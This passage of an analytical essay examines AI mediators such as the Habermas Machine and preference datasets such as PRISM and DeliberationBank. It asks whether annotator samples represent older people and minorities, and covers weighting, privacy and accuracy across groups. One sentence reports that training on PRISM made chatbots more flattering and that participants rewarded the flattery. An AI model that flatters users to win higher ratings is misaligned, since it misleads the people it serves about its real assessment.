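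To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six from the platform and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. In each round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

The machine's win over the human mediators was modest, and the mediators weren't professionals. *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer of the research, calls them untrained, which is a little harsh, since the researchers gave them instructions and offered a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw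 no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. A council should probably care most about those two qualities.

The machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Across three sets of groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth group that was split three to two. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. It did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the increase may be due more to the mediation than to the AI.

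All these participants came from the platform. For the final experiment, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, including Brexit, immigration and the retirement age. Unlike a usual citizens' assembly, the experiment had no expert testimony or fact-gathering phase.

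Members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the platform workers had, and group agreement rose by a similar amount. On some questions, opinion moved the same way across the groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. The researchers checked whether slanted statements could explain the shifts and found no evidence that they did.

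The assembly did not repeat the contest with human mediators, so the 56 to 44 result still comes from platform workers. Yet *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes all 5,734 participants in the research as a representative sample of UK residents, though only the 200 in the assembly were recruited to be one. Chasalow and Levy warn that people tend to apply the word "representative" more widely than those who first used it intended.

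### Similar averages and unequal accuracy

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that the machine performed equally well for the assembly and the convenience samples, and takes this to suggest "some tolerance for demographic misrepresentation in the training procedure". It adds that targeted evaluations are needed to confirm this for particular groups. Tessler and colleagues go a little further and think their approach could likely work for different groups and contexts.

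The inference has some merit, because the reward model uses what each person has written rather than applying one average taste to everybody. If a pensioner and a student who write the same opinion would also rank statements the same way, it hardly matters that the training data contained few pensioners. Participants can also correct the machine through their critiques and votes.

But the assembly tested whether the average member was satisfied, and a tool can pass that test while working badly for a particular group. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts which of two statements a person will prefer 70% of the time for people up to 65, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, for people over 65. Its average accuracy would be 69.25% in a convenience sample where 5% are over 65, and 67% in an assembly where 20% are. The 15-point gap between the age groups becomes a gap of about two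 points between the samples, which nobody is likely to notice in a study of 200 people.

Even that overstates how visible the problem would be, because the researchers compared endorsement and agreement, not the reward model's accuracy. A group of five would have about one member over 65. The system could mispredict that person's preferences and still find a statement that pleased the other four. The group then votes on several statements and criticises the winner, so the final endorsement reflects the whole procedure, including any corrections made through voting and criticism. A ministry that used only the simulated election to save time would have the same reward model without those corrections.

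*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that language models may be less accurate about the preferences of people who don't naturally write in standard English, and that a reward model trained on a homogeneous group may be less accurate for people outside it. Older people might differ from the annotators in how they write and what they think. I don't know of any evidence that the Habermas Machine works less well for older people, but the assembly's averages are not evidence that it works equally well for them.

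A better test would measure the reward model's accuracy separately for each age group, on people whose rankings were not in the training data. A stronger test would train two reward models on equal amounts of data, one from the convenience sample and one from a sample with the right share of over-65s, and compare how well they predict older people's rankings. The assembly is too small to support much of this testing by itself, since even if a fifth of its members were over 65, that would be only 40 people.

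### What weighting can repair

The usual remedy for a lopsided sample is weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Tessler and colleagues used a version of it to adjust the results from their convenience samples for possible demographic imbalance, and found much the same thing. This is reassuring about the experimental results, but it reweights participants' verdicts on the machine without retraining the machine.

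A developer could also weight the training data. Say 1,000 people have annotated a dataset, and only 50 of them are over 65 where 200 are due. Each group's weight is the number due divided by the number present:

| Group | Annotators | Number due | Weight per person | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 50 | 200 | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| 65 and under | 950 | 800 | 0.842 | 800 | 673.7 |
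| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 1,473.7 |

The proportions now come out right, but the estimates become less certain, because a few people count for so much. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ 1,473.7 ≈ 679

The developer has paid 1,000 annotators but gets the precision of an unweighted sample of about 679. If only 10 annotators had been over 65, each would have needed a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would have been about 215. If none had been over 65, weighting could not have corrected for their absence.

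The figure of 679 applies to estimates about the whole population, but estimates about older people still depend on 50 of them. If half of those 50 prefer a certain summary, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for a random sample of 200. In training, a weight of 4 increases the penalty for the reward model's errors on these 50 people, so the model will fit them more closely and may well learn their quirks along with what they share with other people their age.

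Weighting can even make the estimate less accurate. It relies on the over-65s in the sample being like those outside it, and people of that age who do paid tasks online are probably unusual. Suppose one summary of a bus consultation mentions complaints about app-only tickets, and a shorter one omits those complaints. Among all over-65s, 40% would prefer the shorter summary, but among those in the sample, 60% do. Everyone else is evenly split. True support for the shorter summary is 48%, but the sample gives 50.5% unweighted and 52% weighted.

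I would therefore use weighting only to correct small imbalances. When a group's share of the sample is a quarter of what it should be, as in this example, the developer should recruit more of its members, preferably from outside the platform.

### Newer models and artificial participants

Both of the Habermas Machine's models are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022 and which is old by AI standards. The generative model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the reward model has only 1.4 billion. Even so, the explainer *Habermas Machine* reports that the reward model predicted people's rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger and newer model that the researchers prompted but didn't train for the task. At that time, training on the preferences of a couple of thousand people improved these predictions more than a great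 deal of computing power did.

Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one might do better with no special training. That would make a mediator easier to build, but it would leave the question about older people open, because the developer would have replaced a training sample known to have too few people over 65 with one whose composition is unknown.

Later projects have mostly extended the idea and have not retested the original claims on a larger cross-section of the public. In Finland, a citizens' assembly on energy consumption in winter 2025 piloted generative AI to help members write their statement. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation itself to AI representatives. It argues that the Habermas Machine speeds up the mediator but leaves participants with just as much to read and write. Delegation could bring in people who have no time for three evenings of discussion.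 It also makes any difference in accuracy between groups more serious, since people whose representatives misrepresent their views may not be there to object.

Even if an AI can stand in for a busy person, Flechtner's results suggest it would be a poor substitute for the 150 over-65s a developer is missing. The results cover 1,980 simulated deliberations, each among five AI agents, on twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The AI groups began with about a third of the human groups' diversity, measured by how far apart members' survey answers were. Real participants tended to move closer together as they talked, while the agents moved further apart. Telling the agents to adopt different personas didn't reproduce the human pattern.

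Asking real people is also not very expensive. At the £15 an hour that Bakker and colleagues paid, an hour with each of 150 more people over 65 would cost £2,250, plus recruitment costs.

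## What annotators' demographics can and cannot show

Researchers know that the Habermas Machine's training data had too few people over 65 only because annotators reported their ages. Few public preference datasets include demographic records. A developer who has them can compare the sample with a census, correct it by weighting or by choosing a balanced subset, and test whether groups judge texts differently. But knowing an annotator's age doesn't make that person a representative of their age group, and demographic records can reveal who the annotators are.

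### PRISM and its 1,500 participants

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Each participant first filled in a survey on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work, marital status and country, and described in their own words what they value and how an AI should behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. A code links every rating to the profile of the participant who gave it.

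Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in each of the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many platform workers wouldn't dominate. The two matched samples were still somewhat skewed relative to recent census figures, and they could only partly correct this. Everyone took part in English, and the dataset as a whole leans White, Western and educated. The researchers could report these skews because they surveyed participants' demographics and kept the records, without which the skews would have been hidden.

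PRISM contains ratings of short chatbot answers, some of which may have been too alike to bring out disagreement. The ratings can show who likes which answer about abortion or job hunting, but not who would prefer the word "most" to "divided" in a summary of the Mill Road replies.

### How the sample changes the winner

In one of their three case studies using PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that different groups of people talk to chatbots about somewhat different things. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Of all the links tested between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Still, most clusters of similar messages came from people of mixed backgrounds. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some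 version of "Does God exist?" People who asked nearly the same question still disagreed about the answers, so differences in topic don't fully explain their different ratings.

In another case study, the researchers ranked the 21 models using different subsets of participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also disagreed a good deal about which of the top ten models was best.

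The remaining case study matters most for legitimacy. The researchers repeatedly drew random groups of different sizes and makeup from the American sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and looked at how everyone else had rated that model. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others disliked. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population as a whole than groups of 100 people drawn from everyone.

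A hundred white people, however, made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than a hundred people drawn from everyone, but their choices left non-white people worse off. The all-white group probably did better overall because most Americans are white, so its choices reflected the majority's preferences more consistently. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that excluding non-white annotators had improved the dataset. The developer would need the record of ethnicity to see that non-white people were worse off.

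In the same exercise, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the four on offer, which limits what any sample could achieve.

Age may matter more than PRISM could show. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 newer models using 23,404 participants in the UK and the US. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants for both studies. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. These age differences make the Habermas Machine's shortage of older annotators more worrying, although the study measured preferences between chatbots, not endorsement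 of group statements.

### An American panel with few Americans

Other researchers can also use PRISM's records to try to correct the sample. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* drew a panel of 145 PRISM annotators that matched American adults on seven characteristics, including religion and marital status, and trained a model only on that panel's choices. A language model judged the trained model's answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 broadly representative Americans helped write. The judge chose the panel's model over one trained on the choices of all 1,394 annotators 62% of the time, though the panel had supplied only a tenth of the comparisons. Keeping everyone and weighting them by their chance of selection gave a much smaller advantage, 52% to 48%.

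Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part in PRISM's American study. Another 27 came from the British study, and the rest from elsewhere. Under the quotas, a married Protestant graduate from Leeds could take a place meant for an American. Yet a model trained on this panel's data also beat one trained on data from the 230 annotators whom PRISM lists as its representative American sample.

Perhaps the seven characteristics matter more than the country, but there are other possible explanations. The panel method counts every annotator equally, however many comparisons each one made, and that alone may have helped. The researchers also trained on only one panel, so chance in who was selected may explain the result. The experiment gives developers a reason to try balancing their annotators, but it doesn't justify calling this panel American.

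### From one member to the whole group

Suppose that 55% of the town's over-65s and 45% of its younger residents prefer candidate A, the Mill Road summary that says "most". The winner then depends on which group the developer asks. But a guess that a particular older resident prefers A will be wrong 45% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, age explains only 1% of the variation in people's choices.

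A difference between groups can be real, and can even change the result, yet be almost useless for predicting a given person's view. Inferring a person's view from the group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Developers of preference datasets are more likely to make the reverse mistake, inferring the group's view from one or two members. In this example, a single older annotator has a 55% chance of picking the summary that most older people prefer. A majority vote among three older annotators raises that chance to 57%, and a majority vote among 101 raises it to about 84%. Recruiting two or three older people would let the developer report that older people were included, but it would identify the group's preference only slightly more reliably than a coin toss.

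Demographic groups differ in what they ask of AI, often by small amounts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region had the most consistent links with these requests. For instance, people with graduate degrees were somewhat more likely to ask for truthfulness and less likely to ask for politeness.

Even when groups answer differently, training a model on one group's answers doesn't guarantee that it will predict that group's answers best. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,000 online workers whether a moderator should treat pairs of similar comments about different social groups alike. Opinions varied with age, politics and education. The researchers then added data from an earlier study and trained separate models on each group's predictions of what the average American would say. The model trained on annotators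 under 38 scored 62.9% at predicting older annotators' answers, while the model trained on the older annotators' own answers scored 59.1%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

Dividing annotators into narrower demographic groups soon leaves almost nobody in each group. The data contained only five non-white Republican women aged 38 or over, so a model trained on their responses would mostly learn about them as individuals rather than about their demographic group.

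### What predicts a person's judgement

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demographics indicate what people think by checking whether they help a language model predict people's ratings. The study combined five datasets in which 2,614 US annotators had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. One version of the model received only the text. Another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text with an ID number, which let it learn each annotator's habits. For annotators who had appeared in training, demographics improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics added almost nothing.

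The small gain was largest for annotators whose combination of characteristics nobody else shared, and there was no consistent gain for annotators with common combinations. The model was using the four characteristics to identify individual annotators, and had learned little about how, say, 40-year-old women with a college degree rate texts.

Some evidence suggests that demographics do help. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted how offensive individual annotators would find online comments. Using demographics reduced the average error by about 10%, as did using a short survey on people's experiences and opinions of online content. Using both reduced it by 22%, while including annotators' ID numbers made the predictions worse. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss the conflicting evidence without resolving it. If the same annotators appeared in training and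 testing, part of the gain could come from the model recognizing individuals by their answers, because fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of predicting people's ratings across six datasets, testing its models only on annotators who were not in the training data. Examples of a person's earlier ratings generally predicted their other ratings best, followed by "value profiles", short descriptions of the person's values that a language model wrote after reading those earlier ratings. Demographics usually added little. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology were highly predictive and demographics predicted answers better than the value profiles did.

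That exception matters here because a dispute over a bus lane or a prison policy may well resemble a political survey more than a task about rude comments. The other datasets don't justify leaving questions about politics off the annotators' form.

Some questionnaires are more informative than those that ask only about age, gender, race and education. *iNews* (2025) measured how strongly readers reacted emotionally to news stories. The story alone explained 13.1% of the variation in ratings. Adding an extensive set of facts about the reader raised this to 28.6%, close to the 31.7% explained by modelling each reader individually. But an extensive profile is also more intrusive and makes a person easier to identify.

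Another approach is to group people by how they judge. When Sorensen and colleagues did this for ratings of toxic chatbot conversations, the main division was between people who were more and less sensitive to offensive language, and both kinds appeared in every demographic group. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), which studied reactions to things like faces and art, likewise found that personal attributes explained little and that people who shared them were still divided by the main disagreements. Only 10 to 20 judgements were needed to identify a person's pattern. A developer could collect that many in a few minutes, without asking for demographic details such as age.

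### What PRISM's participants preferred two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM's participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries returned. Each compared four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which.

| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Average rating, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM and adjusted to each participant | 31.8% | 5.8 points higher |
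| Trained on all participants' ratings together | 28.5% | 4.3 points higher |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Generic model given a written description of the participant | 17.7% | 3.6 points lower |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people. Adjusting the model to each person added only about 1.5 points out of 100. But training on PRISM also made the models more flattering, and participants rewarded flattery.

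Participants gave lower ratings to models that had been told about them than to models that had not. Models given only a participant's demographics received an average rating of 52, and those also given a summary of the person's past preferences received 59. Both kinds wrote shorter answers than the other models, and participants tended to prefer longer answers, so bad guesses about what a person wants to hear don't fully explain the low scores. Still, these results show no sign that knowing someone's demographics helped a chatbot please them.

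The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and self-description. It read the person's real conversations and tried to pick which of the four versions they had liked best. It succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Yet as a group, the simulated participants scored the four versions almost exactly as the real ones did (a correlation of 0.99), although they swapped the top two. As with the older residents of Mill Road, the group result could be accurate without accurate predictions for each person. A ministry that used simulated residents could therefore reproduce the national average and still misjudge most individuals.

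One finding supports the use of older data. Of the returning participants, 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023 still reflected their preferences, although they now used AI far more often. But only about a third of the original participants returned, and general preferences about how an AI should behave may last longer than opinions about a specific proposal, such as a bus lane.

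### Whether to keep the record

Without demographic records, nobody can detect whether a group has been excluded. PRISM's all-white groups are the clearest example, since the average went up while non-white people lost out. Sorensen and colleagues would rather represent people by their values than by their demographics, but they still consider demographic records important for checking whether a system treats groups fairly. Their method needs that check because some groups may be harder than others to describe in a value profile.

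One objection to recording annotators' demographics is that it encourages developers to reduce people to categories. Sorensen and colleagues note that people can reflect on their values and endorse or reject them, but don't choose where they are born. Fleisig and colleagues worry that predicting a group's opinion makes the group look uniform, and that developers might use the predictions instead of recruiting its members. PRISM-X's participants seem to share some of this unease. On average, they rated personalising a chatbot by asking people what they want at 74 out of 100, and personalising it by inferring this from things like demographics or chat history at 53.

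The other objection is privacy. Suppose the Mill Road developer recruits forty annotators in the town and publishes their choices without names. If the file lists a Sikh widow in her seventies who owns a shop, her neighbours will recognise her and can read every choice she made. Larger datasets have the same problem. Six age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups, five levels of education and four marital statuses make 1,200 combinations, four times the number of people in PRISM's British sample. PRISM replaces names with codes, and its terms forbid users to identify anyone, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that risks remain. Its participants talked about abortion, religion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and many countries' laws give political opinions special protection. Fleisig and colleagues add that members of a persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves, so the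 people with most reason to fear exclusion may leave the form blank.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest asking less invasive questions. In their data, three answers predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographics did: the annotator's race, whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, and which social media they used. Many annotators gave the same three answers, so the model is unlikely to have used them to identify individuals. This result is promising, but race is still one of the three. The other questions can also reveal personal information. Social media use, for example, can indicate age, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that such proxies may introduce distortions of their own. A value profile might be more intrusive than a date of birth, since many people would rather tell a stranger their age than describe their moral convictions.

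Less invasive questions, such as whether an annotator thinks toxic posts are a problem, may help a model predict what people will choose, though for that purpose a developer could often drop demographics and use each annotator's earlier choices. Developers can't use the answers to tell whether a sample left anyone out, because they would need matching figures for the whole population, and no census counts the people who think toxic posts are a problem.

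A developer can still collect less demographic data than PRISM did. To check who is in the sample, the developer only needs to know how many annotators are in each broad group, which an anonymous form stored separately from their choices can show. Checking whether the tool works equally well for older people requires linking ages to choices, but broad age bands are enough, and the developer can delete the links after publishing the accuracy for each band.

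Deleting the links between annotators' profiles and their ratings limits later research. The sortition experiment was possible because Kirk and colleagues had released ratings linked to profiles, and PRISM-X was possible because they could still match returning participants to their old answers. If a town deletes its links and somebody later asks how the summariser treats disabled residents, the town will have to recruit new annotators to find out.

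## What it takes to represent a minority

Suppose the town does recruit new annotators to find out how its summariser treats disabled residents. Before it can interpret the results, it has to decide what treating them well would involve. People who want an AI tool to represent minorities may be asking for any of four things:

| Demand | What it would mean for the six Mill Road shopkeepers |
|---|---|
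| A share of the annotators | Shopkeepers are as common among the annotators as in the town |
| Equal accuracy | The model predicts which summaries shopkeepers will favour as well as it does for other residents |
| Presence in the output | The summary mentions the trouble with deliveries |
| Power to block or dissent | The shopkeepers can stop the council from using a summary they all think unfair, or can add their objection to it |

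A tool can meet one of these demands and fail the rest. Many shopkeepers may have annotated the data, and the model may still predict their preferences badly. The model may correctly predict that shopkeepers will hate a summary, and the town may still use it because the other 34 residents like it. A council could also print the complaint about deliveries in full even if no shopkeepers annotated the data.

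### Six people out of 300

A panel of 300 annotators would be large for a citizens' assembly. If it matches the population, a group that makes up 2% of the country gets six places. Suppose the group is evenly divided between two summaries. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a sample's result and the truth, is then:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.20

The six annotators will typically miss their group's real preference by about 20 percentage points. There is a 22% chance that at least five of them will favour the same summary, which a developer would probably mistake for a clear preference. Reducing the standard error to 5 points requires 100 members of the group, and a proportional panel would need 5,000 people to include that many.

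Small discussion groups have a similar problem. If one person in ten holds a view, the chance that nobody in a random group of five holds it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If an assembly of 200 is split into forty such groups, about 24 of them will deliberate without anyone who holds the view. In the other groups, usually only one person will hold it. An AI mediator, however fair, can't include an opinion that nobody in the group wrote down. A group would need 22 members to have a 90% chance of including someone who holds the view.

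### When a model is equally wrong about everyone

A developer can also measure the model's accuracy separately for each group, but equal scores can be misleading. Suppose everyone in the north of the town wants a swimming pool and opposes a library, and everyone in the south wants the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for both projects in both places passes the test because it is equally inaccurate for north and south, but its predictions hide the disagreement that the council most needs to know about. Lequeu and colleagues use a similar example to argue that developers should check whether the predictions preserve each group's pattern of support, as well as how often they are right.

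High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a group is represented correctly either. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models predict how real American voters voted in three presidential elections, based on the voters' profiles. About 85% of the predictions were right, yet the predicted Democratic share was off by 10 points or more in some demographic groups. This happens when most of the mistakes favour the same party. In a group of 100 voters, 15 wrong predictions shift a party's predicted share by one point if eight favour that party and seven favour the other, but by 11 points if the split is 13 to 2.

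The usual remedies did not help. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer doesn't correct mistakes it makes every time. Instructing it to be fair could double the error for a group, perhaps because groups vote differently and a model that treats them alike will mispredict their votes. Qi and colleagues had more success changing what the model knew about each voter, but the effects were hard to predict. Leaving out education cut the largest error among education groups by 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while leaving out race raised the average group error by more than 40%.

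A tool can also improve the overall estimate without being accurate for every group. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) trained six older models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the 2022 programmes of the two main presidential candidates. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone. The models also tended to predict individual choices better than the assumption that everyone sides with the candidate who shares their politics. Both results are averages, so either could hide a group whose preferences the models predict badly.

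### Votes that nobody cast

Online consultations depend on predictions like these to fill in missing votes. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average person voted on fewer than eleven of them, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022). Before it groups participants, Polis fills each gap with the comment's average vote. On Mill Road, where 65% want to keep the bus lane, Polis would treat a shopkeeper who skipped a comment supporting the lane as mildly in favour.

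More elaborate methods predict each missing vote from the person's other votes or from the text of the comments. Lequeu and colleagues tested several on their four new consultations and ten older ones from Polis and Remesh. If a method preserved the level of support for each proposal, about 95% of its approval rates should fall within the margin of error around the votes people cast. No method met this standard on any of the consultations. The researchers also measured the error for the group whose approval rate was most distorted on each proposal. Even with the best method, that group's rate was off by about 22 points on average. Some of this error is probably noise, because the researchers had to check each group against a fairly small number of votes they had held back, but the predictions are still a poor basis for telling policymakers what a particular group thinks.

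Giving the models more of each person's votes improved accuracy and reduced the distortion within groups, but left the overall approval rates about as implausible as before. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* suggests using earlier votes to decide which comments each new participant sees, so that less has to be guessed. If few shopkeepers have voted on the loading hours, the platform can show that comment to the next shopkeeper who logs on. Asking the shopkeeper seems much better than inferring their opinion, and it takes them a few seconds to answer.

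### DeliberationBank

A group's presence in the output should be easier to check, since anyone can read a summary, but checking is hard at scale. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* presents a serious attempt, a dataset called DeliberationBank. Researchers asked people in the United States ten questions. Five had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI has changed your life. For each question, 300 people wrote an opinion, making 3,000 in all. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions.

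A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people judging each one. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with another summary on the same four points.

The researchers trained their automated judge, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of these responses and tested it on the other 900. It agreed with people far better than general chatbots that had received only instructions. When the researchers showed GPT-5 five worked examples, its correlation on representation rose to 0.37, compared with 0.47 for the judge. On two new topics, phones in schools and flexible working, the judge's correlations dropped to between 0.05 and 0.23. A council that used it to check summaries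 on another new topic, such as a bus lane, should expect correlations closer to these.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also reports that the judge ranked the five summarising models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.70 overall and 0.60 for representation. With only five models, a random ordering would reach a correlation of at least 0.60 about one time in six.

The researchers then had the judge score 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores ranged only from 0.55 for a tiny Qwen model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini, though these models now have newer successors. Summaries improved as the models read more opinions, but stopped improving after about 100. More interestingly, model size made little difference to how well the summaries represented minorities.

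### Two kinds of minority

To study two of the questions more closely, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each. They defined minorities in two ways. They asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. They also converted each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and picked out the tenth of opinions furthest from their neighbours.

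Both kinds of minority got lower scores for representation. For people who felt they were in a minority, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the unusual texts, it was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. That second gap averaged about 0.036 across all ten original questions, or about 0.3 of a point on the annotators' five-point scale. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap almost disappeared.

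Fewer than 10% of the people in either of the two minorities were in both. One person who felt alone had written that it was too early to judge the tariffs, which many others had also said. One of the unusual texts came from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha and didn't feel part of a minority.

These results are suggestive, but three features of the study limit what a developer can conclude from them. The most important is that the judge did the scoring. The gap for unusual texts hardly varied among the 18 models (from 0.031 to 0.040), although they ranged from one that could run on a phone to some of the best available in 2025. The models may all represent unusual opinions equally poorly, or the judge, which was trained on few such opinions, may give them low scores whatever the summary contains. Picking opinions at random doesn't rule out the second explanation. A more direct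 test would be to identify which of the 4,500 annotators held unusual opinions and check whether they also rated their summaries lower.

Each combination of opinion and summary also has just one annotator. The researchers cite earlier work showing that single labels can be good enough when there are many of them, and the choice makes sense for representation, because only the annotator can say whether a summary reflects their view. But a single rating can't show whether the annotator thought carefully or clicked carelessly. The annotators' opinions were not among those summarised. If a model summarised ten opinions and none resembled the annotator's, a faithful summary would get a low rating, and the judge would learn from that rating. Neutrality is more a property of the summary than of the reader, but if 10% of people hold a view, the six annotators for a summary will include none of them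 53% of the time.

Finally, all the annotators live in the United States. The researchers aimed for a representative sample but recruited it through Prolific, so it has the usual limits of samples from an online platform. Who counts as a minority also depends on the country. Opposing government health insurance for everyone is common in American politics but unusual in Britain. A British department could reuse the method but would need British annotators.

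### What a weight of 0.36 means

Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, reached a more encouraging conclusion about minorities. In 77% of the discussions they analysed, the group started out divided, with an average of 29% of members in the minority. The researchers estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first drafts, matching its share of the group, and rose to 0.36 after members wrote critiques.

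To get these figures, the researchers turned every opinion and statement into an embedding and measured its position on a line from "agree" to "disagree". They then found the mixture of the majority's and minority's positions that best reproduced the statement's position. If the majority is at 0.8 and the minority at 0.2, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at about 0.58. Tessler and colleagues think the first draft leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision takes those objections into account.

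This is good evidence that dissenters' views influence the machine's statements, and that a round of critiques helps dissenters. But the figure measures how far a statement leans, not what it mentions. "Residents are mildly in favour of the bus lane" could lean by the right amount for Mill Road and still leave out the deliveries. On that point, outside raters had seen no significant difference between the machine and human mediators. The majority also gained supporters more often than the minority did, in 29 to 32% of discussions compared with 20 to 26%.

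The contrast with DeliberationBank is smaller than it looks. A statement for five people has room for everyone's main point, and the one or two dissenters can critique it. A summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave most of them out, and the people who wrote them never see the summary. A council that wants the Habermas Machine's results for minorities should probably adopt the critique step before the model.

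### Same words, opposite opinion

Both studies rely on embeddings, which can place texts close together because their wording is similar, even when their opinions differ. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* with 875 sets of three texts. Each set had an original opinion, a version that kept most of the words but reversed the position, and a version that kept the position in different words. For example, one original said that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics, and the reversed version said that it should be illegal because religion has a place there. A good measure of opinion should put the original closer to the reworded version than to the reversed one. Three widely used embedding models did so between 6% and 27% of the time, and the best model, Sentence-T5, did so 48% of the time, slightly below the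 50% expected from guessing.

On real opinions the same models scored 58 to 65%, probably because people who agree tend to use similar words. A minority that writes differently from the people it agrees with would lose this advantage. For example, a shopkeeper might describe one terrible morning with a van, while the chamber of commerce writes about "kerbside access". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* suggests that language models could help by turning personal stories into structured arguments. This might get the shopkeeper's point into the summary, provided the shopkeeper can check the rewritten argument.

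For DeliberationBank, this means that some of the "unusual opinions" may be ordinary opinions in unusual words. The Habermas Machine's measure is less exposed to this problem because it uses only the line from "agree" to "disagree" and ignores other differences between texts. But positions on that line explained only 41% of the variation in where people said they stood, so the weights of 0.29 and 0.36 are less precise than they look. Blair and colleagues found that a step similar to the Habermas Machine's, keeping only the parts of an embedding that predict people's votes on the topic, raised Sentence-T5 to 81%. They also improved Sentence-T5 to 80% by training it on artificial examples of the same kind. Like Revel and Pénigaud, they advise against basing binding decisions on the results.

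### How big a minority has to be

No summary can include every opinion, and few people would mind if it left out a trivial one, so a requirement to include minority opinions needs a threshold. One comes from a rule in the theory of elections called justified representation. Suppose a summary has room for *k* opinions from *n* people. If a group of at least *n/k* people all approve of the same opinion, at least one of them must approve of something in the summary.

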